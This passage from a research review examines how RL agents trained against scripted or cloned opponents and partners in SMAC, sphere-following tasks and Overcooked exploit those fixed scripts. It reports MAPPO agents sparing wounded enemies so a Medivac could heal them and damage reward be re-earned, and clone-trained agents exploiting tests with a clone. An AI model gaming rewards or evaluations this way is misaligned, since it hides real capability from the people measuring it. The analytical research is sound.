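| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots; 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings; 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots; 5 Marines against 6 | No good policy with either method |

Agents whose observations were hidden did significantly worse overall, but they failed completely only on the four maps in the last row. The learning side is outnumbered on all four, while the armies are equal on the maps where hiding the observations made no difference. This is probably because a side in an even fight can mistime a few actions and still win.

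Even the blindfolded agents had some information about the enemy, however. SMAC gives every agent a list of the actions that are legal at that moment, and Ellis and colleagues explain in an appendix that both sets of agents kept it. An attack is legal only if the target is within range, so an agent can tell from the list which enemies are close. It could learn a fixed order of preference, such as "attack enemy 1, otherwise enemy 2, otherwise walk east", and take the first action that is legal. If all its teammates had the same preferences, they would focus their fire without any other information. Some of the victories may therefore depend more on this list than on memorised timing.

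Ellis and colleagues also tested how much the agents' value estimates depended on their observations. At each step, QMIX estimates how much reward the team can still expect. The researchers recorded thousands of battles fought by trained QMIX agents, then trained a new network to predict these estimates with some or all of the observations replaced by zeros. When they masked everything, the network could use only the time step. Even so, its error was 5 to 10 per cent of the average value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15 per cent.

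This shows that battles on a given map run much the same course every time, but it is weaker evidence that agents don't need to look at the opponent. The remaining reward depends mainly on how far the battle has progressed, so a network could predict it accurately without being able to pick which enemy to shoot. Choosing well depends on small differences between actions.

### Fixed starts and fixed rules

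The argument for memorised sequences holds only if the battle always starts in the same way and the enemy always follows the same rules. SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' replacement, removes the first condition. It draws the type of each unit at random and varies where the armies start. In some battles they face each other in mirror-image positions, and in others the enemy surrounds the learning side. Units also have their true sight and attack ranges instead of one range for all.

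Open-loop agents failed on every SMACv2 map, including those where QMIX and MAPPO won often. They could still see which actions were legal, so that information alone is not enough to win when the starting positions vary. Consistent with this, masking everything in the prediction test increased the network's error by at most 7 per cent of the average value on the original maps, but by at least 12 per cent on the SMACv2 maps. A scripted enemy therefore does not by itself make memorised sequences work.

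SMACv2 kept a scripted enemy but changed the script, because an order to march to a fixed point is little use when the learning side could be anywhere. Rutherford and colleagues report that the new script uses information about the whole map to send each enemy unit after the nearest opponent. If two opponents are about equally close, the unit switches back and forth between them. They call this exploitable. For example, two agents could take turns being slightly nearer, so that the enemy walks back and forth while their teammates shoot it, a trick that a human player would soon stop falling for.

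An agent that used this trick would have to watch positions closely, so it would count as a closed-loop policy and do well on SMACv2. The open-loop test detects agents that don't observe the enemy, so it would miss one that observes carefully and has learned the habits of one script.

Michalski and colleagues saw a related trick in their own simulator. On a map where both armies include a Medivac, a flying medical unit, MAPPO agents killed the enemy's Medivac last. They stopped shooting wounded enemies so that the Medivac could heal them, because damaging a healed unit earned the reward again. Their average score was 24.63, above the intended maximum of 20. The reward design was mainly at fault, since a human opponent would also heal wounded soldiers. But the trick also depended on an enemy that never retreats or changes its plan when the other side stops shooting.

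The agents had also adapted to the game's physics. Michalski and colleagues moved agents from their simulator to the original SMAC, where the enemy is given the same kind of order but units move and attack slightly differently. On the map with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, the average score fell from 20 to 8.96. A poor result in a new setting therefore does not by itself show that the enemy's script was the problem.

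A direct test would keep the game the same and change the enemy's rules. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) made this possible by adding mixed enemy scripts and self-play to SMAC. *HLSMAC* (2025) describes that work as a response to algorithms that exploit the weaknesses of static opponents. In one set-up in *SLICR* (2026), agents train against level-8 built-in opponents and frozen teams that learned by one method, then face level-10 built-in opponents and frozen teams that learned by another. Changing the level may have no effect, given Michalski and colleagues' check, although SMAC-Hard uses different maps. The unfamiliar learned teams are the more convincing part of the test.

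Rutherford and colleagues instead wrote a new simulator, SMAX, with a better script. Its enemy units find their opponents without seeing the whole map. When the two armies are equal, a team could win half its battles by copying the script, so agents that win less often have failed to learn something a simple program can do. SMAX also supports self-play, which is difficult in StarCraft II.

### Policies written as programs

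In November 2026, Zhang, Cui and colleagues, in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, used programming instead of training to control the units on four SMAC maps. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the GPT-6 Astra model, wrote a program to control the units, watched how it did in trial battles and revised it, with up to 1,600 battles per map. In one condition Codex could read the environment's source code, and in the other it had a task description, the interface documentation and the results of its trials. During battle, every program received only the unit's own observations, its legal actions and its previous action.

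| Battle | QMIX win rate | Program written without source code | Program written with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 69.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 94.8% | 79.0% | 85.3% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 6.3% | 93.0% | 100% |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Average | 42.7% | 91.5% | 96.2% |

Codex's programs also needed far less practice to reach an 80 per cent win rate on the first map, about 19,000 steps of play compared with 1.6 million for QMIX. The QMIX scores understate what reinforcement learning can do, because training stopped at about two million steps. Ellis and colleagues cite earlier work with near-perfect win rates on most SMAC maps.

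The average was less than five percentage points higher when Codex could read the source code. Each condition had only three runs, and the averages varied by about four points from run to run, so the difference could be chance. There are good reasons to expect a small effect. StarCraft II is closed-source, so the readable code would cover how SMAC presents observations and calculates rewards, but not how the game's units choose their targets. Codex could also learn about the enemy from the trial battles in both conditions, and the model's training data probably included plenty about StarCraft tactics.

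The programs can be read directly, unlike a neural network. In the one for three Stalkers and five Zealots against a slightly larger army, a Stalker retreats if an enemy Zealot comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 shortly after the Stalker has fired. Each Zealot scores the enemy Stalkers it can see by distance, health and shields, and attacks the one with the lowest score. Because all five Zealots use the same formula, they tend to choose the same target without communicating. The program also counts its own steps, and during the first 25 it shifts every retreat in a set direction. This small part of the policy depends on the step count, as an open-loop policy does.

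The rest depends on seeing the enemy. When Zhang and colleagues cut the sight range from nine map units to five without changing the programs, the win rate fell from 100 to 6 per cent on this map and from 85 to 4 per cent with eight Marines against nine. With three Stalkers against five Zealots, the programs still won 93 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also had Codex adapt its eight-Marine programs to other Marine battles, with one revision and no further practice. The new versions won 94 per cent of battles with 10 Marines against 11, 14 per cent with 5 against 6, and none with 27 against 30. These tests changed the size of the battle but not how the enemy fought, so they don't show how the programs would perform against an opponent that doesn't chase a retreating Stalker. But anyone who reads the kiting rule can see that it relies on the enemy giving chase, and could write an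 enemy script to test it.

### From opponents to partners

The equation for memorised sequences applies to partners as well as enemies, because F includes the response of whoever else is present. A household robot that always starts in the same kitchen with the same scripted person could learn a sequence of movements and never look at the person. Retraining the robot with the partner hidden and checking whether it does any worse, as in Ellis and colleagues' test, would reveal this. A robot can also exploit its partner's script, for example by relying on the partner to always step aside, just as a conversational assistant can overfit to the simulated user it trains with.

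In SMAC, an agent's partners are other learning agents, not scripted ones. They train together, and Samvelyan and colleagues had them all share a single network. A memorised sequence works only if every teammate keeps to its own part, so a person who took over one of the units could ruin it within a few steps. None of these SMAC experiments included people on either side. Michalski and colleagues mention human opponents as a possibility, but their simulator would first need controls for a human player.

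Evidence about human opponents comes from another game. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes agents that learned to beat the fighting game's built-in AI but would not have challenged even low-level competitive players. The paper attributes this to the built-in AI's narrow, exploitable strategy, which was nothing like how experienced people play. An agent that trained against copies of itself for a week did much better and beat two highly ranked players. Then someone discovered that crouching at the edge of the stage made it stop attacking and eventually fall off the other side. It had probably never encountered this tactic in training, because its copies had no reason to use it.

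Self-play is a more natural replacement for scripted opponents than for scripted partners. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy guarantees a minimum average result against every possible opponent, and self-play can approach that strategy. Cooperative games have no such strategy in general. In Garrido-Merchán's three-action game, two copies of an agent can do well together by settling on either the first or the second action, but a copy that has settled on one may fail with a new partner who has settled on the other.

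A human opponent who notices that an agent always takes the same route can set an ambush, while a human teammate can adjust their own plans to it. A rigid agent's score with a helpful person may therefore overstate its own ability.

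## Learning by following: scripted demonstrators, then human ones

In some StarCraft battles, agents won without watching the scripted opponent. By contrast, in a task built by researchers at Google DeepMind, agents that trained without a scripted peer scored nothing. Their paper, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), describes an agent that learned to follow a hand-coded expert around a route and to keep going after the expert had disappeared. The agent could then do the same with recordings of a human player, although it had seen no human play in training, which makes the study a strong case for scripted peers.

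### A hidden order

The world is a square of bumpy ground with obstacles and several coloured spheres. The learner has to visit the spheres repeatedly in a certain order, but nothing in the world shows the order. It gets 1 point for the first sphere it enters. After that, it gains a point for each correct sphere, loses a point for each wrong one, and gets nothing for going back into the sphere it has just left. The program picks a new order and new positions for every episode. The reverse of the correct order scores equally well, so a random guess at the order of n spheres is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

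The program gives the expert, a scripted bot, the correct order of the spheres. A path planner steers the bot from one sphere to the next, and it jumps or crouches when it bumps into a low obstacle. None of these rules makes it wait for the learner, check that the learner is following, or repeat a step.

Such an expert is useful only if it reveals something the learner cannot see. The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* proves that the expert's behaviour is irrelevant if the learner observes the complete state, stores a separate value for every state and action, and receives rewards that don't depend on the expert. The best action then follows from the state alone. In the sphere task, the learner cannot observe the order, and it cannot memorise it during training because the order changes every episode. In the SocialAI School's imitation task, by contrast,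 the objects always worked the same way, so agents could ignore the demonstrations.

### Learning from experts by predicting what comes next

The task extends Goal Cycle, a grid game that Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Agents had to visit three identical-looking goals in the right order, and lost 1.5 points for visiting a wrong one. The experts were agents that the team had already trained, and they had to find the order by trial and error. Each agent turned from red to blue as it earned points and back to red after a penalty, so a learner could see how well the others were doing.

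Ordinary PPO learners did not benefit from the experts. In every run they settled on entering one goal, for the guaranteed point, and then stopping. Ndousse and colleagues explain the difficulty with a simpler game in which the only reward lies behind a locked door. PPO belongs to a family of methods that adjust a policy π in proportion to

Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · R_t

where R_t is the reward that the learner collects after step t. If the learner watches an expert open the door but earns nothing itself, every R_t is zero. The whole sum is then zero, so the demonstration leaves the policy unchanged.

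The team's solution was to make the same network predict the next observation, ŝ_{t+1}, and to penalise the average error:

(1/T) Σ_t | s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1} |

A door that opens unexpectedly causes a prediction error, so the network changes even when no reward arrives. To predict well, the network must also anticipate the expert's movements, which are part of its input. With this addition, the learners outscored the experts by the end of most of the five runs. The learners waited while an expert tried the goals and took the penalties, then followed once the expert had found the order. Agents that made the same predictions but trained alone still stopped after one goal.

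The learners' skills carried over to new settings. The team moved learners from three goals to four, where there are six possible orders instead of two, and to two larger maps with walls, each with new experts. The learners did better than agents trained alone or trained to copy recorded expert actions. With four goals, the original three-goal experts repeatedly chose wrong orders and earned large negative scores.

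The drawback was that a learner could come to depend on the experts. After about 500,000 episodes with them, one learner began to perform worse when alone, because it avoided exploring when it had nobody to follow. When the team changed its training to 75 per cent solo episodes and 25 per cent with experts, it could still follow them, and it did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

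### Measuring transmission

Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted an agent that could see a new route once and remember it after the expert had left, which Ndousse and colleagues' agents could not do. They measured this with a transmission score:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score in an episode. A_full is the agent's score when the expert is present throughout, A_solo is its score when the expert is absent throughout, and A_half is its score when the expert is present for only the first half.

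Suppose the agent earns nothing alone, a fraction f of the expert's rate while the expert is present, and a fraction r after the expert leaves. Then A_full is fE and A_half is (f + r)E/2, so the score is (3f + r)/4. An agent that follows perfectly scores 0.75 if it remembers nothing and 1 if it remembers perfectly. Following therefore counts three times as much as remembering. An agent that does equally well with or without the expert scores 0, however skilled it is.

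In a small, empty world with four spheres, training went through four phases. The agent first learned to move around, then to follow the bot (transmission score 0.75), and then to remember (close to 1). In the last phase its transmission score fell back towards 0 while its points kept rising, because it had learned to work out the order by testing spheres itself. It even outscored the bot it had learned from, which always walks to the centre of each sphere although touching the edge is enough. Agents that trained alone, with no bot to follow first, never learned to experiment this way.

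### Removing one ingredient at a time

Bhoopchand and colleagues identified five ingredients: an expert, memory, an attention loss, expert dropout, and varied worlds whose difficulty adjusts automatically. They removed each ingredient in turn, testing the variety and the automatic adjustment separately, and trained each version from ten random starting points.

| Ingredient | What the team did instead | Result |
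|---|---|---|
| An expert | Trained the agent alone | Scored nothing and learned to avoid the spheres |
| Memory | Used a network of equal size that keeps nothing from one step to the next | Scored nothing |
| Attention loss | Trained on reward alone | Scored nothing and treated the expert as background |
| Expert dropout | Kept the expert visible all the time | Learned faster at first but could not continue alone |
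| Automatic adjustment of difficulty | Drew worlds evenly from the whole range | About half the transmission score in complex worlds |
| Varied worlds | Used the most difficult worlds from the start | Hardly learned |

The attention loss has a similar purpose to Ndousse and colleagues' prediction. During training, it penalises the network for errors in estimating where the expert is relative to the agent. The network needs the expert's true position only at this stage. In agents trained with the attention loss, the team found individual memory cells whose activity showed whether the expert was present, but they found none in agents trained without it.

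The automatic adjustment controls seven settings, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles and the expert's speed. The program widens a setting's range when the agent's transmission score at the edge of that range rises above 0.85, and narrows it when the score falls below 0.75. This keeps the worlds difficult enough that following the expert remains worthwhile, so the agent does not reach the fourth phase and become independent. The team's preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), says this was deliberate, because the team wanted to study transmission.

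### Why a disappearing expert teaches memory

If the expert is always visible, an agent that only follows it gets as much reward as one that also remembers the route, so training does not favour remembering. Expert dropout changes this by switching the expert between visible and hidden with probability p at each step. Training episodes lasted 1,800 steps, and p ranged from 2/1,800 to 40/1,800. Each visible or hidden spell lasts 1/p steps on average, so the average ranged from 900 steps down to 45.

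The spheres still give rewards while the expert is hidden. An agent that can only follow the expert stops collecting rewards when the expert disappears, and over many episodes it gets about half the reward that an agent with perfect memory would get. The order of the spheres changes every episode, so the agent cannot store it in the network's weights, which stay fixed within an episode. It has to store the order in its memory cells while the expert is visible, and it cannot predict when the expert will vanish.

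To test recall, the team showed the agent a demonstration for 900 steps and then left it alone for nine more 900-step periods. It kept scoring well for several periods, although its training episodes had lasted only two periods. An agent trained with an expert that was always visible failed in the first period without one.

Another test, borrowed from research on imitation in animals, relied on the fact that both directions around the spheres earn the same reward. The expert bot demonstrated one direction or the other over 1,000 trials, and the agent's direction matched in every cycle it completed. The agent was therefore following the demonstrated direction, not just treating the expert's presence as a cue to start a route it would have chosen anyway. The test doesn't show whether the agent remembers the order of the spheres or only a path across the ground. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest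 testing this by moving the spheres at the moment the expert leaves.

### Human demonstrations

For the human demonstrations, a team member who knew the correct order played each test task alone. The researchers recorded the player's movements and replayed them to the agent, with collisions switched off so that the agent could not get in the way. Unlike the bot, the player took a few seconds to start and followed a slightly different path each round.

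In one representative training run, the final transmission score with these recordings was 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres, and lower with five. If the agent scored nothing alone, 0.85 could mean perfect following with 40 per cent recall, or 85 per cent of the expert's rate both before and after the expert left. Either way, the agent remembered much of what it had seen. In the longer recall test, the pattern was the same with human recordings as with the bot.

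The agent could therefore learn a route from human movement after practising only with scripted demonstrators. But the human's movements were recorded, so the person could not respond to the agent. The test also used only one player, a member of the team, and Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make statistical claims about people in general.

They used recordings because live players could not take part in enough tests during training. Using people in the training itself would have been harder still, because it took more than 300 hours with 192 simulations running at once. Replacing the bot with people at the same pace would have required over 57,000 hours of human play.

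### New routes and clumsy experts

In further tests with the bot, the agent, which had practised with five spheres, remembered five-sphere routes of every shape, as well as four-sphere routes. With six spheres, it remembered routes that did not cross themselves, but could only follow those that did. It also stopped remembering when both the terrain and the obstacles went beyond the range it had trained on, though it still followed almost perfectly.

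The preprint also reports tests in which the bot moved erratically, as it never had in training. The agent could still follow the bot with up to 50 per cent noise in its movements, and could remember the route with up to 30 per cent. The agent had therefore not overfitted to the bot's exact way of walking, which helps explain why it could also use a person's less regular path.

### The expert that is always right

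The bot moved imperfectly in these tests, but it still visited the spheres in the correct order. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues paired the same kind of agent with an "anti-expert" that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed it and was repeatedly penalised, even though it received its latest reward as an input. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent also kept repeating a wrong route after the bot disappeared.

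Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained with correct rewards competently pursues the wrong goal. In training, following the expert always meant visiting the spheres in the right order, so nothing in training required the agent to distinguish the two.

Here, unlike in most of the SocialAI experiments, the partner's fixed behaviour contributed to the failure. The agent relied on the expert never being wrong, which is a case of script exploitation. The automatic adjustment probably contributed too, by keeping the agent from learning to test spheres itself. But a human demonstrator who never made a mistake would have taught the same habit. Ndousse and colleagues' experts did make mistakes while searching for the order, and the learners held back until an expert had found it.

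A programmer can also write an expert that is sometimes wrong. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents with an expert whose information they had deliberately corrupted, so that the agents would learn to explore as well as copy. The expert was always visible in the first trial of an episode, then gradually less often, and was gone by the last. In the tests, the best agent of each generation served as the expert for the next. Performance rose over the generations and exceeded that of agents that learned alone with the same total amount of experience. No people took part, so the experiment does not show whether these agents would judge correctly when to trust a person.

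### When the expert has nothing to show

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) applies the same transmission score to a game like Minecraft, with 22 possible achievements, in which agents gather materials, make tools and fight off monsters. Learners trained alongside experts scored −0.056, or −0.010 with Ndousse and colleagues' prediction loss, and neither score differs clearly from zero. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers need methods that are better at social learning than the existing ones.

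Another explanation is that the demonstrations probably contained little that the learners could not discover for themselves. Learners that could not see the experts averaged 15.44 achievements, compared with 15.84 for the experts. A learner that exactly matched the experts would have had a transmission score of only 0.025, so the experiment had almost no room to detect a benefit. The procedure for making a pickaxe is also the same in every episode, and the learners had 100 million steps in which to discover it.

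### What a follower does not have to do

A scripted expert suits the sphere task because information only needs to flow from the expert, which has the order, to the learner, which needs it. The expert's rewards do not depend on the learner, and the learner can benefit without influencing the expert or understanding its intentions. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) reports simulations in which agents that watched an expert formed flexible representations of their environment from simple social cues, without inferring anything about the expert's mind.

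The success therefore does not show that a script can teach negotiation, mutual adjustment or the repair of misunderstandings. A person leading someone along a route may stop when the follower falls behind, or go back to a sphere that the follower missed. The agent never encountered an expert that did this. It might treat going back as part of the route, and it had no way to ask. A programmer could write a bot that waits and goes back, but the team did not test one.

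The agent matched the expert's direction perfectly, which is a success as imitation. But two people choosing between equally good routes would both have a say, and the agent got no practice at making suggestions. It also followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next, which shows that it had not learned to object to a bad plan.

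## Overcooked: training with a frozen copy of human play

Players in the cooking game Overcooked share one score and can easily get in each other's way, whereas the expert's score in the sphere task did not depend on what the learner did. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the game to test whether agents work better with people after training with a model of human play. Their training partner was fixed, like the scripted peers in the earlier cases, but its rules came from recordings of people rather than from a programmer.

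### The kitchens

Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, each cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them, for example to pick up an onion. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, but they cannot talk. A test game lasts 400 steps.

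| Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for some jobs than for others |
| Coordination Ring | The players travel around a narrow loop and can block each other |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across the central counter is faster than carrying them around it |

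### Why a partner's mistake matters more in cooperation

Self-play has produced agents that beat experts at Go and other competitive games without having played a person in training. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why self-play may not work in cooperative games. In each tree, the agent moves first and the human second, and each chooses left or right.

In the competitive game, the agent aims for a high number and the human for a low one. If the agent goes right, the human's best reply is to go left, which gives the agent 3. The agent predicts a lower number from going left, so it goes right. If the human then goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7.

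In the cooperative game, both players want a high number. The agent goes left because both get 8 if the human then goes right. If the human goes left by mistake, both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

More generally, let u(a, b) be the agent's payoff when it chooses a and the human replies with b. In competition, the agent plans for min_b u(a, b), so an unexpected reply can't leave it worse off than planned. An agent that expects ideal cooperation plans for max_b u(a, b), so its payoff from an unexpected reply will be at most what it planned for.

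An agent trained only with itself has a further problem, because its partner always shared its habits. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which a person would not immediately understand.

### Making the clones

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing over the internet. They discarded unfinished games and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long.

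For each situation s_t in which a person took action a_t, the cloned model gives a probability to every possible action. Behaviour cloning adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(a_t | s_t)

The loss is small when the model gives high probabilities to the actions people took. Because there were so few recordings, the team gave the model 64 hand-picked numbers instead of the full picture of the kitchen. These included the distances to the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest pot in each stage of cooking.

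The team divided the recordings for each kitchen into two random halves and trained a clone on each. One clone served as the training partner, and the other stood in for a human in tests so that no agent would face the exact partner it had practised with.

The clones sometimes repeated an action forever, such as when two of them kept walking into each other. The team therefore added a hand-written rule that made a clone act at random after three or more steps in the same position, so even this copy of human play was partly scripted.

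A clone can also drift away from human behaviour during a game. One unusual action may lead to a situation that no recording contains, where the clone's next prediction is less reliable, so errors can compound. If a clone has a 1 per cent chance of going astray at each step, its chance of getting through 400 steps without doing so is 0.99^400, or less than 2 per cent.

### Learning with a clone

The team treated the training clone as part of the environment, which made the task a one-player problem, and trained the learner with PPO. In most kitchens, however, agents that started with a competent clone never learned to cook properly and relied on the clone to score points. The team therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the copy of the learner with the clone. This was unnecessary in Forced Coordination, because a learner that doesn't contribute there scores no points.

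They compared this clone-trained agent with two others. One had trained only by self-play. The other came from a population of three agents that trained with each other, in which altered copies of the best agent regularly replaced the worst.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with partners like themselves, but their scores fell sharply with the test clone, and they struggled to match a simple agent that imitated people. The clone-trained agent did much better and came closer to the score of an agent trained with the test clone itself.

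### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played in all five kitchens with one of the three types of agent. An analysis of variance showed that average scores differed between the agents, F(2,224) = 6.49. If the agents were equally good, differences at least this large relative to the spread of each agent's scores would occur in only about two in a thousand studies. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01).

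The advantage appeared in three kitchens. In the other two, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone-trained agent did only about as well as the better of its two rivals. Carroll and colleagues suggest this was because the clones in these two kitchens were poor models of people. Pairs of clones scored well below the average human pair there, while in the other kitchens most clones scored close to the human average.

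The result also depends somewhat on which games count. Some participants hardly tried to cook and instead got in the agent's way, apparently to see how it would react. The team excluded these games and some broken recordings, 41 in total. With the uncooperative games included, the clone-trained agent's lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06), though its lead over the population-trained agent remained significant. An agent in real use would also meet people who test its limits, so the analysis that includes these games deserves some weight.

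In Asymmetric Advantages, the team observed that the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot. If a person started filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for them to deliver a soup from the top. The clone-trained agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually acted as if traffic would flow in one direction for each part of the job. When a person came the other way, they kept colliding until the person gave up. The clone-trained agent kept to the shorter route when fetching a soup, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

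The clone-trained agent had bad habits too. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, it left most of the hard work to its partner, as it had with the clone in training.

### People adjusted, but the clone did not

In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always carried a finished soup to the counter by the same route, even if a person was standing in the way. People noticed this and learned to keep the route clear. Carroll and colleagues think such adjustments helped the rigid agents most, and that this is why the clone-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than with the test clone.

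The clone could not adjust in this way because it had no memory of its partner, so an agent trained with it could not learn to use a person's ability to adapt. For example, going clockwise around the ring every time might help with a human partner, who would get used to it. With the clone, this consistency brings no reward later in the game, just as leading the always-A partner brought none in the ten-round game.

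Training one clone on many people's games adds another problem. If half the players always give way in a corridor and half never do, a clone without memory can only learn to give way about half the time, which none of the players did.

Carroll and colleagues suggest giving the model of the human a memory, or explicitly modelling how people learn. They also propose recording people playing with the latest version of the agent and retraining the clone on those games. This would bring people back into training at intervals.

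### Human, or merely varied?

The clone may have helped mainly because it acts more randomly than a self-play partner, rather than because it plays like a human. Its randomness leads the learner into a wider range of situations, and an agent that has practised in more situations should cope better with any new partner. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it unlikely, for two reasons.

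Their first reason is that population training should also make an agent more robust, yet the population-trained agent failed in much the same way as the self-play agent. This is a weak test, because a population of three agents that learned together is not very varied.

The second reason comes from agents that plan their moves by search instead of learning them. Such an agent can compute a sensible plan from any situation, so lack of practice cannot be the problem. It still did badly with the test clone when it assumed an ideal partner, mainly because the clone moved more slowly than assumed. It did much better when it had an exact model of the test clone. But when it used the training clone as its model, it often got stuck in loops with the test clone and earned little or nothing. The experiment therefore supports the value of an accurate human model, but not of the training clone.

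Carroll and colleagues concede that training across a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. Two later studies tested parts of this idea.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, wrote a set of tests with clear right answers. In one, the partner has stopped moving, and the agent should pick up the soup and deliver it without help. They then changed the training in several ways:

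- Starting practice games from situations in human recordings helped agents pass more of these tests, but did not raise the average score of clone-trained agents with a separate set of artificial partners.
- Replacing one clone with 20 improved both measures. All 20 had learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random starting points, so the gain probably came from variety.
- Using hand-written partners, which planned ahead but had human-like flaws such as hesitation, generally gave worse results than using clones, although these partners were more varied. The team suspects that they were too varied for the agent to learn from.

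Variety therefore helped, but more variety was not always better. None of the trained agents scored above 65 per cent on the tests. One of the hand-written partners, at its most capable settings, scored between 75 and 95 per cent across the test categories. A script that plans can handle unusual situations that a learner has never practised.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, separated situations from partners more fully. They trained ten self-play agents and collected situations from games between them. Each agent then started its practice games from these situations, but still played only with itself. The average score between agents from different training runs rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit, from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring, and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination.

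Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from too narrow a range of practice situations. The results in Forced Coordination fit this best, since agents there scored almost as well with strangers as with themselves after the change. In Coordination Ring, the gap was still 71 points, down from 118. The test partners were other self-play agents, so the experiment does not show that the same change would be enough for agents to play well with people.

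Training with a clone of human play did not prepare the 2019 agent for everything a person might do. When Gessler and colleagues tried the public demonstration, they found that all the agents, including this one, could stall if a person left plates on several counters, even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. Some stood in a corner, while others kept putting down an onion and picking it up again.

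### Clones as test partners

Many researchers adopted the test clones as a convenient substitute for people. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) checked how well the clones represented the players they came from. For each recorded game, they calculated a player's share of the onions put in the pots and of the soups delivered. Some people did nearly all of one job, while others divided the work differently. The clones' games covered only a small part of this range.

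Yu and colleagues compared two agents that had trained with different sets of artificial partners. In Counter Circuit, the agents averaged about 107 and 110 points with the clone. With people, the first averaged about 157 and the second about 136, a difference of one soup per game. Tests with clones alone would have made the agents look equally good. Only 12 people played in each kitchen, and the agents moved more slowly with them than with the clone, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

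The test is even easier for an agent that has also trained with a clone. The training and test clones were built by the same method, with the same 64 inputs, from the play of the same group of people, so they probably share habits that real people lack. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) relied on people to judge clone-trained agents, and they warn that such agents can exploit tests with a clone. This exploitation is script exploitation with a cloned partner, and it means that the 2019 scores with the test clone overstate the benefit of training with a clone. The study with 60 people is therefore the better evidence.

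### A new partner for every game

Liang and colleagues wanted a model that could produce many kinds of partner instead of one average player. Their method, GAMMA, has two parts. An encoder reads a recorded game τ and summarises the player's style as a code z of 16 numbers. A decoder then predicts the player's actions from z and from h_t, the game so far. Training maximises

E_q[ Σ_t log p(a_t | z, h_t) ] − β · KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) )

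The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, with weight β, keeps the codes q(z | τ) close to a standard normal distribution, so that a code drawn at random should produce a plausible player. During training, the program draws a new z for each game, and the learner has to infer from its partner's actions what kind of player it is. The partner model is frozen during this stage, as the 2019 clone was, but unlike the clone it can respond to what happened earlier in the game.

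Liang and colleagues assumed that a researcher would have only 20 to 50 recorded human games, which is very little data for such a model. In the version that performed best, they therefore trained the model first on 100,000 games between artificial agents and then fine-tuned it on the human games. They also averaged the codes of the human games to get z̄ and sampled new codes from N(z̄, I).

They tested nine agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and a harder kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter. In the harder kitchen, players can cook onion or tomato soup but lose the dish if they mix the two ingredients. The table shows five of the agents.

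| What the agent trained with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| The best of three varied sets of artificial partners | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| A clone of human play | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, human games only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA, artificial games only | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| GAMMA, artificial and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

These scores suggest that both sides of the dispute were partly right. The agent trained with varied artificial partners easily beat the clone-trained agent in Counter Circuit, but the clone-trained agent was well ahead in the harder kitchen. Artificial partners in that kitchen may miss whole strategies that people use. One set of these partners never learned to cook with tomatoes, and neither did the GAMMA model trained on their games.

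GAMMA trained on both human and artificial games had the highest average score in both kitchens, but its lead over the simple clone in the harder kitchen was not statistically significant (p = 0.426). The human games seem to have added less than the artificial ones. Adding them to the artificial games raised GAMMA's score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and by 5 in the harder kitchen, where the gain is within the margin of error.

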